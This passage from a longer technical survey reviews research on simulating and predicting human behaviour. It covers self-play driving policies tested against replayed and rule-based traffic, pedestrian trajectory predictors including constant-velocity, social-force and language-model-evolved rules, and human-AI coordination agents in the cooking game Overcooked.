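Distelzweig and colleagues built a harder test, BehaviorBench. They selected 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction from the Waymo dataset, let a policy control one car, and varied the traffic around it. The policy scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise scores up to 100 depending on comfort and lane keeping. The self-play driver in the table was trained with a simple reward and no anchor. The hybrid uses a rule-based planner and switches to the self-play policy when the planner finds no acceptable maneuver.

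| Surrounding traffic | Self-play driver | SMART | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers of the same type | 59.5 | 33.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple car-following rule | 45.1 | 28.1 | 57.1 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 36.8 | 62.9 |
| Aggressive self-play drivers | 46.5 | 23.7 | 53.2 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 40.1 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Replayed people | 37.1 | 38.3 | 52.4 |

Each driver did best in the traffic most like its training. The self-play driver did best among other self-play drivers and worst among replayed human drivers, where it also caused the most collisions. SMART, which had learned from human driving, did best among replayed human drivers.

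Longer training did not solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps, testing them throughout. With the simple reward, the drivers' collision rate with each other stayed close to zero, while their collision rate with rule-based cars was about ten times as high and did not steadily decline. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap, so describing good driving better does not by itself prepare a policy for people who drive differently.

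More varied training appears to help more than longer training. Distelzweig and colleagues write that GIGAFLOW's random reward weights narrow the gap but require an enormous amount of training. They did not test GIGAFLOW or TerraZero, so it is unclear how well either would do on BehaviorBench. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 200 hardest scenes, drivers trained by pure self-play caused collisions with rule-based cars in 42.8% of runs after training on ten scenes, but in 3.8% after training on 50,000. Adding an anchor from 30 minutes or more of human driving brought the rate to between 2.2% and 3.6%, a less consistent gain than in tests with replayed human driving.

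### Replayed people do not react

Replayed traffic repeats recorded human movements regardless of what the simulated driver does. If the simulated driver stops where the recorded one did not, a replayed car may hit it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report at-fault collisions separately from the total, though they note that even some at-fault collisions are practically unavoidable, such as when a replayed car cuts in with almost no room.

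Because replayed cars don't react, they can also distort measures of driving quality. When Wang and colleagues surrounded one NOMAD driver with replayed traffic, it reached its goal less often than when it drove among copies of itself. They suggest that it attempted merges that would have worked if the other driver had given way. A real driver might have given way, so the replay may have caused some of these failures. The driver's realism score rose in the same test, perhaps because the cars around it moved as they had when the recorded driver responded to them.

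A policy can even learn to exploit the replays. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers against replayed traffic, without self-play, so these drivers learned to drive in traffic that doesn't react to them. Their at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of any driver trained by self-play, but it was 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves, which do react.

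A replayed driver brakes only if the recorded one did, so a replay cannot test predictions of how one car's actions will affect another driver, such as the prediction the robot needed in Swamy and colleagues' lane merge. A model that correctly predicts cooperation can therefore look wrong. Rule-based cars and imitation networks do react, but their reactions are themselves predictions of what people would do. None of these four studies put its simulated drivers among real people, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to the road.

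### Customs that no map records

A map's lane directions can show that traffic keeps left, but not how small a gap drivers accept when they merge or whether they let someone in from a side street. Wang and colleagues name local driving culture as a limitation of their method. Their realism score captures such customs only as far as they affect the recorded movements, and it doesn't directly measure horn use, signaling or courtesy gestures.

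If several ways of driving earn the same reward, the penalty in NOMAD's formula favors the one most like the anchor, so a simulated Singapore driver will probably tend to follow Boston's customs. An anchor may not represent drivers in its own city either. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned theirs only from the people driving Waymo's own vehicles, whom they describe as expert drivers. They chose this group partly because its recordings were the cleanest.

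A detailed reward does not avoid the problem, because it replaces the habits of one city with the researcher's idea of normal driving. Randomizing the reward's weights helps only if the range includes the local style. A policy that can drive in many styles also needs a way to pick the right one for the city, which a map doesn't provide.

Since half an hour of driving was enough for a useful anchor, a developer could record that much in the new city. This would cost very little, though the simulation would then depend on some local data. Wang and colleagues' comparison with Singapore data suggests a modest benefit at best, but the traffic there was so sparse that local customs had little chance to matter. The benefit might be larger in busier traffic, although half an hour of ordinary driving may include few of the contested merges and turns in which customs differ most.

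## Pedestrians and household movement in unfamiliar places

A person on foot can stop, turn around or cut diagonally across a square, whereas lanes limit where a car can go. A mobile robot on a sidewalk or in a kitchen has to predict where each person nearby will be over the next few seconds to avoid hitting them or blocking their way. Many recent predictors are neural networks trained on recordings of people walking. Simpler predictors rely on assumptions about how people walk, and some need no training data.

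### Three simple assumptions

The simplest assumption is that people keep walking as they are. If $p_t$ is a person's position at time step $t$, the constant-velocity model predicts the position $k$ steps later as

$$\hat p_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

In the standard test, the predictor receives a pedestrian's positions at eight moments, 0.4 seconds apart, and forecasts the next twelve. If she has been covering half a meter per interval, a forecast that she will keep walking the same way puts her six meters farther on after 4.8 seconds. If she stops immediately instead, the average displacement error is 3.25 meters.

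The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, adds a goal and other people. In a common simplified form, it treats both as forces that change the velocity $v_i$ of walker $i$:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0 e_i - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} A\,e^{-d_{ij}/B}\,n_{ij}$$

The fraction pulls the walker toward her preferred speed $v_i^0$ in the direction $e_i$ of her goal, and a smaller $\tau$ makes her adjust faster. The sum pushes her away from every other person $j$, along the direction $n_{ij}$, and each push weakens as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows. With a strength $A$ of 2 m/s² and a range $B$ of half a meter, the push is 0.27 m/s² at one meter and 0.74 m/s² at half a meter. If the walker is alone and already heading for her goal at her preferred speed, her velocity stays the same, as in the constant-velocity model.

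A planner needs a map and a list of likely destinations, and it can rank the destinations with the Boltzmann formula. Suppose someone starts ten meters from the door and eight from the sofa, and after walking five meters is five meters from the door and seven from the sofa. Continuing to the door would make the whole trip ten meters, the same as the direct route, but going to the sofa would make it twelve meters instead of eight. With a penalty of 1 per meter and $\beta = 1$, the four extra meters make the door about $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely as the sofa, if both were equally likely at first. The planner then predicts a short path to the door.

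### Constant velocity and the networks of 2019

In 2019, the constant-velocity model could still outperform the best neural networks. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared them on the ETH and UCY recordings, which show 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses. They tested the networks on each place after training them on the other four. The constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.39 meters, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for the two best networks that made a single prediction.

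The gap was widest in a scene called Hotel, where the constant-velocity model's error was 0.27 meters and a standard recurrent network's was 2.91 meters. Most people in Hotel walked up or down the picture, while most people in the other scenes walked across it. Schöller and colleagues conclude that the networks, which never received a map, learned the usual directions of movement from the training paths and wrongly applied them to Hotel. Developers can reduce this effect by giving the network relative movements instead of positions and by rotating the training paths at random.

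The networks also made little use of their other inputs. Removing the older part of a person's path did not make predictions worse, and adding neighbors' paths made them slightly worse, if anything.

Some networks produce 20 possible paths, and researchers score only the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took. Schöller and colleagues gave the constant-velocity model the same advantage by varying its direction at random. Its average error was then 0.28 meters, against 0.32 for a network called Social GAN. However, Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes.

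### Rules written by a language model

Networks have since become much more accurate on these scenes. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple rules still transfer better to a new dataset. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the rules as short Python programs.

The search starts from the constant-velocity model, and the language model writes a varied set of alternative rules. Each rule outputs 20 possible paths per person, and the system scores it by its squared error on recorded walks. The language model then compares better and worse rules, writes hints about what made the difference, and combines their code. It also rewrites good rules from earlier rounds, using a count of how often each of the 20 paths came closest to the real one. In one count, a straight line came closest 67 times and the next best path 10 times. A full search takes about five minutes and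 costs five cents, and the finished rule runs without the language model.

Zhao and colleagues evolved rules on four of the ETH-UCY scenes and tested them on the fifth. They also applied the rules zero-shot to the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead footage of people on a university campus. They compared the rules with three neural predictors trained on the same source data. The table gives average displacement errors for the best of 20 predicted paths, or for the single path if a model predicts only one.

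| Method | ETH-UCY, held-out scene (meters) | Stanford (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved rules | 0.35 | 12.59 |
| EigenTrajectory (network) | 0.21 | 14.55 |
| MoFlow (network) | 0.20 | 17.14 |
| Trajectron++ (network) | 0.31 | 46.84 |
| Constant velocity, random directions | 0.47 | 16.28 |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | 18.82 |
| Social force | 1.06 | 33.64 |

The two columns use different units, so only the rankings can be compared. All three networks did better than the evolved rules on ETH-UCY but worse on the Stanford data. Zhao and colleagues put the evolved rules' improvement on the Stanford data at more than 20%. That is correct when the comparison is with the hand-written rules, but the advantage over EigenTrajectory was 13%, and only 7% for the position at the end of the path.

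EigenTrajectory also did better than every hand-written rule on the Stanford data, so not all the networks failed. It builds its predictions from a small set of principal motion patterns, and this restriction may have helped it, much as smooth curves helped Yao and colleagues' small model predict how cars move on one unfamiliar dataset.

The new location alone does not explain why the networks did worse than other methods, because they did best on ETH-UCY, where each test scene was also missing from the training data. The recording method also changed, as it did with the driving datasets, so differences in how people walk may explain only part of the result.

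Scores from different studies are not directly comparable either. For constant velocity on the same five scenes, Schöller and colleagues report 0.39 meters, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.52. Schöller and colleagues included people who stayed in view for as few as two predicted steps. Short forecasts are easier, so this may explain part of the gap.

### What the evolved rules compute

The evolved rules contain no goals and no map. The one for the scene Zara1 divides its 20 paths among four strategies:

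- Ten paths continue the average velocity of the last few steps, with random variation that grows with the person's speed.
- Five rotate the direction of travel, to allow for curves.
- Three are meant to avoid collisions with people nearby.
- Two slow the person down sharply.

In one version of the code, a neighbor shifts a person's predicted path sideways by less than a centimeter over the whole forecast, so the collision avoidance has almost no effect. The same line of code cuts the person's speed by 10% at every step, so she covers little more than half the distance she would at constant speed. These paths amount to further predictions that the person will slow down. The rule therefore assumes that people mostly carry on as before but may veer or slow down.

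The social force model, which contains more theory, had about twice the error of constant velocity on ETH-UCY. Zhao and colleagues observe that rules more complex than constant velocity generally did poorly on this data. The recordings list positions but not destinations, so anyone applying the social force model has to guess the goal, and a wrong guess throws off the whole predicted path. The comparison is evidence against this version of the theory, with its hand-set parameters, but it is little help in judging how useful a correct goal would be.

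The evolved rules still predicted movement in crowds poorly. In UCY's university scene, the busiest of the five, their error was 0.51 meters, barely below the 0.53 meters of a constant-velocity model with random directions. MoFlow, a newer network, had an error of 0.23 meters. Newer networks apparently use information in such scenes that the rules don't include, although the scores don't show whether that information concerns interactions between people.

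### Networks trained on more varied movement

The networks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison were trained on only four scenes at a time. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025), in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, instead trained a network on a large synthetic dataset with more varied situations. At test time, the network receives examples of other people's paths along with the path it has to continue, and adapts to these examples without further training. It outperformed even fine-tuned models on several public datasets.

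Varied training therefore seems to help with pedestrians as it did with cars, but this method also relies on relevant example paths. Where nobody has walked yet, a developer would have to borrow them from elsewhere. Fujii and colleagues select examples that resemble both the person's past path and a first guess at the future one, so the quality of the borrowed examples would matter.

*Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) describes a model of how everything in a scene moves. The model had not been trained for prediction, but the paper reports that it predicted pedestrians' movements in the Stanford data about as well as Social-LSTM, a specialized network from 2016. After brief fine-tuning, it did better than Social GAN. General knowledge of motion can therefore replace some pedestrian data, but matching a ten-year-old network is a modest result.

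### Turns and stops indoors

Constant-velocity prediction works best when people walk steadily, which they do less often indoors. In *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information*, Burns, Khanum and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which 83% of adults' strides were steady outdoors, compared with 51% indoors. For their own study, they recorded nine people in ten university buildings walking between everyday tasks, such as opening a fridge or turning on a sink. The participants wore glasses that tracked their movement, surroundings and gaze.

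The researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible path in many small steps, to predict the next five seconds of movement. They averaged 16 generated paths into one prediction instead of scoring only the best one, because a robot has no way to pick the most accurate path in advance. The table shows the median of the average displacement error in meters.

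| Predictor | All | Steady | Turning | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| Network | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Network, given the goal | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Network, given a short path to the goal | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The network had only a small advantage when people walked steadily, but it roughly halved the error for turns. Much of this improvement came from information about the layout. A version that received only the person's own movement was less accurate than assuming constant velocity during steady walking. It tended to predict too little movement, apparently because the person might stop or turn. Adding a map of the obstacles removed this disadvantage and reduced the error in the harder cases by 30% to 40%. Gaze was especially useful for predicting when someone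 would slow down, since people looked at the object they were about to use.

Knowing the goal helped more than any other addition. The error for slowing down fell by two thirds, because the person usually stopped at the goal. Adding a planned path then improved predictions of turns. Speeding up remained difficult to predict, because knowing the goal does not help predict when someone will set off.

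These results support the idea behind goal-based planning, but they depend on knowing the goal. Burns and colleagues took the goal from the part of the recording that the network was supposed to predict. A robot would have to infer it, perhaps from a description of the person's routine. People also often strayed from the shortest path, so the researchers recomputed the path every five seconds from the person's actual position.

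### New people and new places

Burns and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether a network was trained on data from the person it is tested on. They trained nine networks, each without one participant, and tested each on the participant left out. For comparison, they tested a network trained on all nine participants. They tested only on trials of four tasks that every participant had done in the same building, and they excluded these trials from all training.

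Leaving the person out raised the median error only from 0.61 to 0.64 meters. The error rose from 0.84 to 0.85 meters for turns and from 0.67 to 0.76 meters for slowing down. One likely reason is that people moved through the building in much the same way. The eight participants who took the same routes typically deviated from the average path by 0.17 meters.

The choice of trials affected the error more than the choice of person. The network trained on everyone had a median error of 0.45 meters on the full test set, which included other routes through buildings it had trained on, but 0.61 meters on the four standard tasks. For turns, the errors were 0.60 and 0.84. An unfamiliar layout may explain the difference, though the standard tasks may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

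The participants were also alike in ways that probably helped the network. All nine were women who knew the buildings, and their average age was about 25. The small increase in error is good evidence that the network did not depend on one person's gait or pace, but much weaker evidence that it could predict the movement of a child or a visitor looking for the right room. The recordings also contained few crowds, so they do not test whether people who have never been observed avoid one another in the same ways as people who have.

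## Players in unseen kitchens in the game Overcooked

When two people share a kitchen, the best next step for each depends on what the other is about to do. Researchers study this with a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game in which Hong and colleagues' agent learned to leave plates near its partner. Two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving station, which earns the team 20 points. At every step, each player moves in one of four directions, interacts with the object in front of them, or waits. A typical game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute.

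The rules are the same in every kitchen, but the best way to cooperate is not. Most studies use five kitchens that come from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some of the jobs, so the team does best if they divide the work accordingly.
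- Coordination Ring is a loop, and players who go around it in opposite directions block each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Knowing that a partner likes to walk clockwise in one kitchen doesn't help predict what they will do in another where players have to pass onions across a counter. The goal and the recipe stay the same, so a planning model can use them in the new kitchen, whereas a behavior-cloning model has to learn from examples how the recipe applies to a kitchen it has never seen.

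### Partners trained with a copied human

Self-play works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, the same mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent picks an option worth 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

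To find out whether human data would help, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They split the games in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. They then trained an agent with one imitation model as its partner and used the other in place of a human to test it. In this test, the agent scored much higher than agents trained by self-play. They also tested the agents with 60 people recruited online. The agent trained with an imitation model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

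The self-play agents had learned to act as if their partners would play like them. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would go around in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way. They also predicted their human partners' actions poorly, while the clones predicted them reasonably well.

The evidence from real people is weaker than the evidence from the proxy. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, some because they were incomplete and many because the participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over plain self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

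The study also provides little evidence about new kitchens, since the researchers trained separate agents and clones for each one. Even with separate training for each kitchen, the clones needed 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and a rule that made them move at random when they got stuck. They still played much worse than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

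### Starting from competent play

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, tried to build a single human model that works in many kitchens. They assume only that people act more like an optimal player than like a random one. Ordinary cloning starts from a network with random weights, which gives every action a similar probability. The network then has to use scarce human data to learn basic facts, such as that onions go in pots. Yang and colleagues start from a network that can already cook, so that the data only has to teach it how people differ from a good player. Their method has three steps:

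1. Train a network by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from about 10 trillion possible layouts, each measuring 7 by 5 squares.
2. Use that network's weights as the starting point for the human model, and train it by behavior cloning on games from a small number of kitchens. In one variant, only the last layer of the network changes in this step.
3. If the aim is a robot partner, train another agent by trial and error to play well with the human model across the whole range of kitchens.

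Researchers simulating drivers used the reverse order. They first trained an anchor policy to imitate human data, then kept the self-play policy close to it.

The human players in this study were simulated. At each step, a simulated player had a 50% chance of waiting; otherwise, it took the next step of an efficient plan for its current task. Yang and colleagues based the waiting rate on recordings of real players, who waited 40% to 65% of the time, probably because the game runs too fast for them to do something useful at every step. The simulated player played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, which produced 32,000 actions to learn from. Yang and colleagues then tested the human models in five other kitchens, chosen to range from easy to hard.

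The plain clone scored zero in all five kitchens. It completed some of the early steps but got stuck before delivering a soup. The models that started from self-play delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated humans. The original self-play network scored far higher than the simulated humans and never waited, so it was a poor model of them.

The prediction error gave a very different ranking. The table shows the negative log-likelihood per action.

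| Human model | Training games | Test kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 1.34 | 1.60 |
| Started from self-play | 1.09 | 1.70 |
| Started from self-play, only last layer trained | 1.23 | 1.61 |
| Plain clones trained on games from the test kitchens | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Of the three models that had no data from the test kitchens, the plain clone had the lowest error in those kitchens, but it was the only one that could not cook.

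### Why the prediction error was misleading

Yang and colleagues looked separately at the steps where the simulated player waited and those where it did something else. They found that the plain clone had kept its error low by overestimating the probability of waiting, which worked because waiting was the most common action.

Two very different models can have the same error. Suppose a player waits half the time and otherwise takes the one action that helps get the soup served. Model A makes the same prediction in every kitchen, giving waiting a 50% probability and each of the other five actions 10%. Model B also gives waiting 50%, but it gives 40% to the action it predicts is useful and 2.5% to each of the other four. In a new kitchen, Model B identifies the useful action correctly half the time.

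| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error when the player waits | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Error when the player acts and the model's guess is right | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Error when the player acts and the model's guess is wrong | 2.30 | 3.69 |
| Average error | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the two models played the game, Model A would move at random and almost never finish a soup, because a soup takes a long series of actions in the right order. When Model B does something other than wait, it picks the useful action 42.5% of the time, compared with 20% for Model A, so it has a much better chance of finishing a soup. But negative log-likelihood scores one step at a time and penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so Model B's more frequent choice of useful actions doesn't improve its score. This may be why the unfrozen model that started from self-play had the highest error in the table.

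The example also suggests that none of the three models predicted individual actions well. If Yang and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, Model A's error of 1.50 would be lower than that of all three. Someone who knew only how often the simulated player waits could then have predicted its actions in a new kitchen better than these networks did. The clones trained on games from the test kitchens had an error of only 1.10, so the player's actions were far from unpredictable.

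Matching people's scores is not a sufficient test either. When Yang and colleagues tuned one version of their simulated player to match real people's scores, it waited only 4% of the time. Its error in predicting real people's actions was 3.19, much worse than the 1.79 from giving all six actions equal probability. They also point out that a model could match people's scores perfectly by memorizing the recorded games. A human model should therefore pass both tests, predicting people's actions and matching their scores, and it helps to report errors for waiting separately from errors for other actions.

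### How far the simulated players resemble people

The simulated player suited the method very well. It was an efficient planner that paused at random, so a network that had learned to cook by self-play mostly had to learn to pause. Nearly all of the gap between the simulated player's score and the optimum came from these pauses, which weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that the large gap made the test fair. They also tried two versions that sometimes chose worse moves or more distant onions, and preliminary results were similar. These versions also made their mistakes independently at each step, as in the Boltzmann formula. Real people may have stable habits that no version included, such as always using the same pot.

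The results for robot partners have the same limitation. When paired with the simulated humans, partners trained on the improved human models scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes only by a little. In most of the test kitchens, they also did at least as well as partners trained in that kitchen with data from it. They tended to stay out of the other player's way, whereas the self-play agent often forced that player to change course.

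The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent, which used no human data. In 2019, training with a clone worked better than self-play, but those clones used hand-designed features and data from the kitchen being tested. A human model that cannot do the task is apparently a worse training partner than a copy of the agent itself.

### Predicting consistent mistakes

A player who makes the same small mistake every time is hard to describe as an efficient planner with random lapses. Laidlaw and Dragan developed the Boltzmann policy distribution for such people, including the commuter who kept taking the second-best route. It assigns a probability to each whole policy $\pi$:

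$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following the policy $\pi$. A policy that wastes a few steps on every soup has a slightly lower $J$ and remains plausible, while one that never delivers a soup is very unlikely. As a person plays, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the policies that fit their actions so far.

Suppose a player repeatedly has to get around a counter, and both ways are equally long. Half of all players go right 90% of the time, and the other half go left 90% of the time. Before we see this player move, we predict a 50% chance that she goes right. After she goes right once, the probability that she prefers right is 90%, so the prediction for her next trip is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. After a second trip to the right, it is 89%. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality still predicts 50% however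 often she goes right. If going right were a little slower, the policy distribution would start with a lower probability for it, but that probability could still rise as she kept going right.

A policy covers every situation that can come up in a kitchen, so there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a network that receives the current situation and 1,000 random numbers. Each set of numbers makes the network play in a different but consistent way. They train the network both to score well and to produce varied policies. They then use 50,000 of these policies to generate games, and train a transformer on the games to predict each action from everything that happened before it. This requires no human data because the reward in Overcooked is known.

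The test used games of about three minutes each between real people, which Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three of the kitchens. The policy distribution's prediction error was almost as low as that of a behavior-cloning model trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy did no better than random guessing.

This is a good result for a structured model, because the clone had data from the kitchen and the policy distribution had only the game in progress. Applying the policy distribution to a new kitchen requires more computation but no new recordings of people. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the clone in a kitchen it had no data from, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it would have done much worse there.

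Waiting complicates this comparison too, since it made up most of the recorded actions. Laidlaw and Dragan trained the same kind of transformer on games played by random policies unrelated to making soup. Its error was similar to those of the clone and the policy distribution, largely because it kept predicting that the player would stay put. When they excluded the waiting steps, the version based on random policies did badly, so knowing the goal clearly helped to predict what people did when they acted. On the remaining steps, ordinary Boltzmann rationality did better than on the full data but still worse than the policy distribution, and the clone was slightly more accurate than the policy distribution.

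Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners with players drawn from the policy distribution. When paired with a model trained to imitate human players, these partners consistently outscored partners trained on Boltzmann rationality. Letting them remember the player's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method was designed to learn from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory were harder to train. They did not test the partners with real people.

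### Training in many kitchens without a human model

An AI player might not need a model of human behavior to cooperate with people. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) train one agent by self-play in a huge number of kitchens. Two agents that always play in the same kitchen can learn an arbitrary habit, such as both walking clockwise, and then fail with anyone who walks the other way. When the kitchen keeps changing, most such habits stop working, so the agents have to respond to the pots, the onions and each other.

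The first test used a small game where two players earn points by standing on different target squares. Agents that always trained from the same starting position did badly with new partners, because both might head for the same square. When the starting positions and targets varied during training, agents scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with new partners on a layout they had never seen.

The researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard Overcooked kitchens and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving stations at random. It can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. They trained the agents for 3 billion steps, excluding the five original layouts. For comparison, they trained agents in a single kitchen with two established methods that also use no human data. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents at different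 stages of learning. E3T trains an agent with a partner that acts partly at random.

In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained with either single-kitchen method scored zero with new AI partners. They had apparently learned sequences of moves for one kitchen rather than how to make soup in general. The agents trained in many kitchens still delivered soups. Extra training in one of the standard kitchens improved their play with new partners there, but made them worse in the 100 new ones.

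The researchers then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agents trained in many kitchens had never seen either layout. They scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents but lower than E3T agents, both of which had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. But participants rated the agents trained in many kitchens as the most adaptive, most consistent and least frustrating partners, and these agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may have reduced these agents' scores when the people played inefficiently.

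The test kitchens were only partly new, because training included kitchens with the same walls but with the equipment in other places. Yang and colleagues' test kitchens also came from the same range of layouts as their training kitchens. Neither study shows how well an agent would perform in a kitchen of a very different shape or size.

An agent can also cooperate well with people without predicting them well. Yang and colleagues took a self-play network, trained in much the same way as these agents, and tested it both as a partner and as a human model. It was a surprisingly good partner for the simulated humans but a very poor predictor of them, because it never predicted that anyone would wait. Jha and colleagues measured scores and ratings, not predictions, and an agent that yields whenever someone comes close can be pleasant to cook with even if it can't predict what that person will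 do next.

### Adding varied partners

Jha and colleagues also tried varying both the kitchens and the partners, by training with partly random partners in many kitchens. The average score with new AI partners in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They thought this harder training probably needed larger networks and more time.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combine varied partners and varied kitchens in training. They first train a population of agents by self-play in many kitchens, and keep early versions of each agent to serve as less skilled partners. They then train a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens. They also train the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which encourages it to learn to anticipate its partner because that state depends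 partly on what the partner does.

In a study with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, this agent scored higher than all five alternatives. Four of them had trained in the kitchen where they were tested, and the fifth had trained with Jha and colleagues' method. Participants also found the new agent more adaptive and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study, so it is unclear whether the new agent would beat it.

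Zhang and colleagues' agent could predict AI partners' movements well above chance. When they removed the prediction task, the agent did worse with new AI partners. A model of the partner therefore seems useful, even if the agent learns it from other AI agents rather than from people.

### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar habits

An agent can fail with a new partner because the two have incompatible habits, or because the partner's play leads to situations the agent never met in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained ten agents by self-play in each of the five standard kitchens and paired them with one another. They then repeated the training, but at intervals they had the agents play each other, saved every tenth state from these games, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play.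 Each agent still trained only with itself, but it now practiced in situations that other agents' play had led to.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with another agent | Varied starting states, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
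| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents worked well together. In the other three, training from varied starting states recovered most of the lost points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come mostly from states the agents never visited in training, and that this raises concerns about methods tested only in this game.

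The finding suggests that agents trained with clones in the 2019 study might have become better partners for people simply because clones play erratically, which leads an agent into more varied states. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. Their best counterevidence was a planning program that recomputed the best joint plan at every step. It needed no training, so no state was unfamiliar to it, yet it also did much worse with the human proxy than with itself, apparently because it planned for a faster partner. Giving it the correct human model improved its score. They could run this test in only two kitchens, but it indicates that wrong assumptions about people also hurt performance. They suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts to settle the question, which is close to what Jha and colleagues later did.

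Training in many kitchens succeeded, as we would expect if unfamiliar states were the main problem. In Counter Circuit, the self-play agents that Jha and colleagues trained in a single kitchen followed a fixed route and used at most one of the two pots, while the agents trained in many kitchens moved around much more of the room. Jha and colleagues believe that the latter learned general norms of cooperation, such as getting out of the way. The results fit that explanation, but broader experience of the game could also explain most of them.

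Yang and colleagues' prior may also have worked for a different reason than the one they give. Self-play in many kitchens teaches a network to recognize what matters in a layout, which would help it learn from human games even if people were far from optimal. The variant in which only the last layer learned from the human games supports this explanation, since it did about as well as the full version or slightly better. The study did not include a comparison with a network that had seen just as many kitchens but had not learned to play well, which could have distinguished between the two explanations. Laidlaw and Dragan's prediction results are less affected, because they come from recorded games between people and don't depend on how well an agent plays with a new partner.

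Gessler and colleagues' evidence is limited because all the partners were AI agents trained in the same way, and people may play in ways that none of these agents would. The varied starting states also came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had some indirect experience of how the others play.

Habits matter more when players can't see all the information they need. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which the recipe changes and, in some of them, only one player can see it. Agents trained by self-play invent private codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one of these kitchens, agents trained with varied starting states scored 165 when paired with themselves but −16 when paired with each other. Scores can fall below zero because players lose points for serving the wrong soup. Zhang and colleagues found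 a similar problem in a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, agents trained by self-play in many environments scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

Varied starting states helped more where a partner's action had an obvious meaning. In another pair of new kitchens, a player who knows the recipe can reveal it by starting to cook. There, the varied starting states raised the average score with another agent from 36 to 112 in the smaller kitchen, but only from 40 to 60 in the larger one. People would signal in their own ways, which an agent trained only with other agents has no way to learn.

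## Behavior written as short programs

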